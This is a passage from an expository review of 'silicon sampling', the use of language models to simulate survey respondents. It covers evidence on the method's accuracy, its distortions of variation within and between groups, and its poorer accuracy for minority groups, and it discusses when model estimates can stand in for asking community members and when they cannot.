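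All 16 interviewees had chosen to use language models, so the study leaves out the editors most opposed to them. Interviews also can't show how often each kind of breach occurs.

### Replacing survey respondents with models

Social scientists disagree on the wider question of whether models can replace human participants. In silicon sampling, a researcher gives a model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman from Ohio, and asks it to answer a survey question as that person would. Repeating this with many descriptions produces a simulated survey at a small fraction of the cost of a real one.

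The method's early results were encouraging. As *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) recounts, GPT-3 reproduced the spread of opinion in a major American election survey when given respondents' demographic details. Simulations improve when the model has more information about each person. In one experiment, models given the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant predicted that person's survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers later.

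*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a public dataset for building "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins answered about 72% of the questions held back for testing correctly. That is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies that people were consistent about 82% of the time. But each twin needs hundreds of answers from a real person, so the method extends a survey rather than replacing it. The accuracy figures also need a baseline, because in Ziaei's 12-country study, always giving the most common answer was slightly more accurate than the base model.

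Language models often estimate overall averages well. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reviews work in which simulated answers closely matched public opinion on many questions. The simulated answers were least accurate on socially sensitive topics, where the models drifted towards socially desirable answers. Many questions about norms are socially sensitive.

A large Pew Research Center test was less favourable. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

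### Too little variation and too much difference

Critics of silicon sampling say that models' answers vary too little and that they exaggerate group differences. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes the lack of variation, along with flattened or caricatured groups, as a consistent finding. Both criticisms can be true, because a model's answers can differ too little within groups and too much between them.

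Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that gives every simulated person their group's most likely answer would have everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no.

| | People | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share saying yes | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between groups | 20 points | 100 points |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0 |
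| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The simulation gets the overall result and the total variance of 0.25 exactly right, but everything about the groups wrong. Accurate averages are therefore no evidence that a simulation represents the people behind them. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) takes its title from the same distinction.

Models sometimes exaggerate the differences between groups and sometimes understate them. When Eriksson and colleagues asked models for the average rating in each society, the answers made the societies look too alike. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found both errors, depending on the topic. The models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways. Researchers therefore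 can't correct the output by widening or narrowing every gap by a fixed amount.

Ratto also reports that the models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. A model could fail that test even if it reproduced the differences between groups exactly. If the true figures for two groups are 40% and 60%, the average of 50% is off by 10 percentage points for each. A model that gave 55% and 75% would get the gap right but be off by 15 points for each. Calculating the average also requires having already surveyed people.

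The models did worse for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The pattern also appears outside North America. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), a study of Singapore, cites earlier work there that found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian respondents, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Simulation may work worst for groups that are hard to survey, even though that difficulty is what makes simulating them appealing.

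One likely reason is that outsiders write much of the text about such groups. If most of the English text about Malay Singaporeans came from journalists, officials and tourists, a model could reproduce that text perfectly and still give an outsider's view. Researchers prompt the model to answer as a Malay Singaporean, but its training text seldom identifies who wrote it. To check this, researchers could ask members and non-members to predict the group's answers, then see whose predictions the model's answers resemble more.

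The choice of task matters too. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* cites evidence that models describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they simulate it. This resembles the gap between predicting norms and using them. Someone who wants to know how many Hindi speakers would object to a plain verb would therefore do better to ask the model for a percentage than to have it simulate 1,000 Hindi speakers. The percentage may still be wrong, but a single estimate is less likely to be mistaken for data. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes this danger as a gap between "survey-shaped output and valid evidence".

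### When a model is enough and when only members will do

A model's output is the right evidence when the question is about the model. To find out whether a chatbot uses Hindi honorific verb forms less often for women than for men, researchers should count those forms in the biographies it writes, regardless of how Hindi speakers use them.

Researchers can also reasonably use a model for planning. Before a survey on honorifics, they could use one to look for ambiguous questions and to guess which cases will divide people, such as whether to use an honorific for a disgraced film star. A bad guess would do little harm, because people would still answer the survey. The survey results suggest that a model's estimate is usually good enough as a first answer for broad comparisons within a well-documented society, such as whether shouting is less acceptable at a funeral than at a party.

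Models can also make a human sample go further. Prediction-powered inference works for simulated answers as well as for machine labels. With n human respondents and a very large number of simulated ones from the same population, the estimate of an average is about as precise as one from

n / (1 − ρ²)

people, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for those same people. With 300 respondents and a correlation of 0.5, the result is as precise as a survey of 400. With a correlation of 0.3, it is equivalent to only 330. The human answers keep the average honest, but the saving is modest unless the model predicts individuals well.

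Researchers need to consult members of the community when they want to know how much people disagree, how a minority differs from the majority, or what people do but seldom write about. They also need members to learn about norms that have changed since the model was trained, and to find out whether the community would accept a particular text. The crowdworkers' preference for GPT-4's rewrites shows that readers' approval cannot replace members' judgment. Researchers studying Wikipedia's norms should ask its editors, preferably several for each passage to measure disagreement.

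Some organisations rule out simulated opinion. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, states that real people answer all of Pew's surveys. Pew accepts that models may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but holds that the point of polling is to ask real people for their views. The argument is stronger for a community's own rules. A model might correctly predict how Hindi Wikipedia's editors would vote on a standard for honorifics, but the standard would have no authority until the editors agreed to it.
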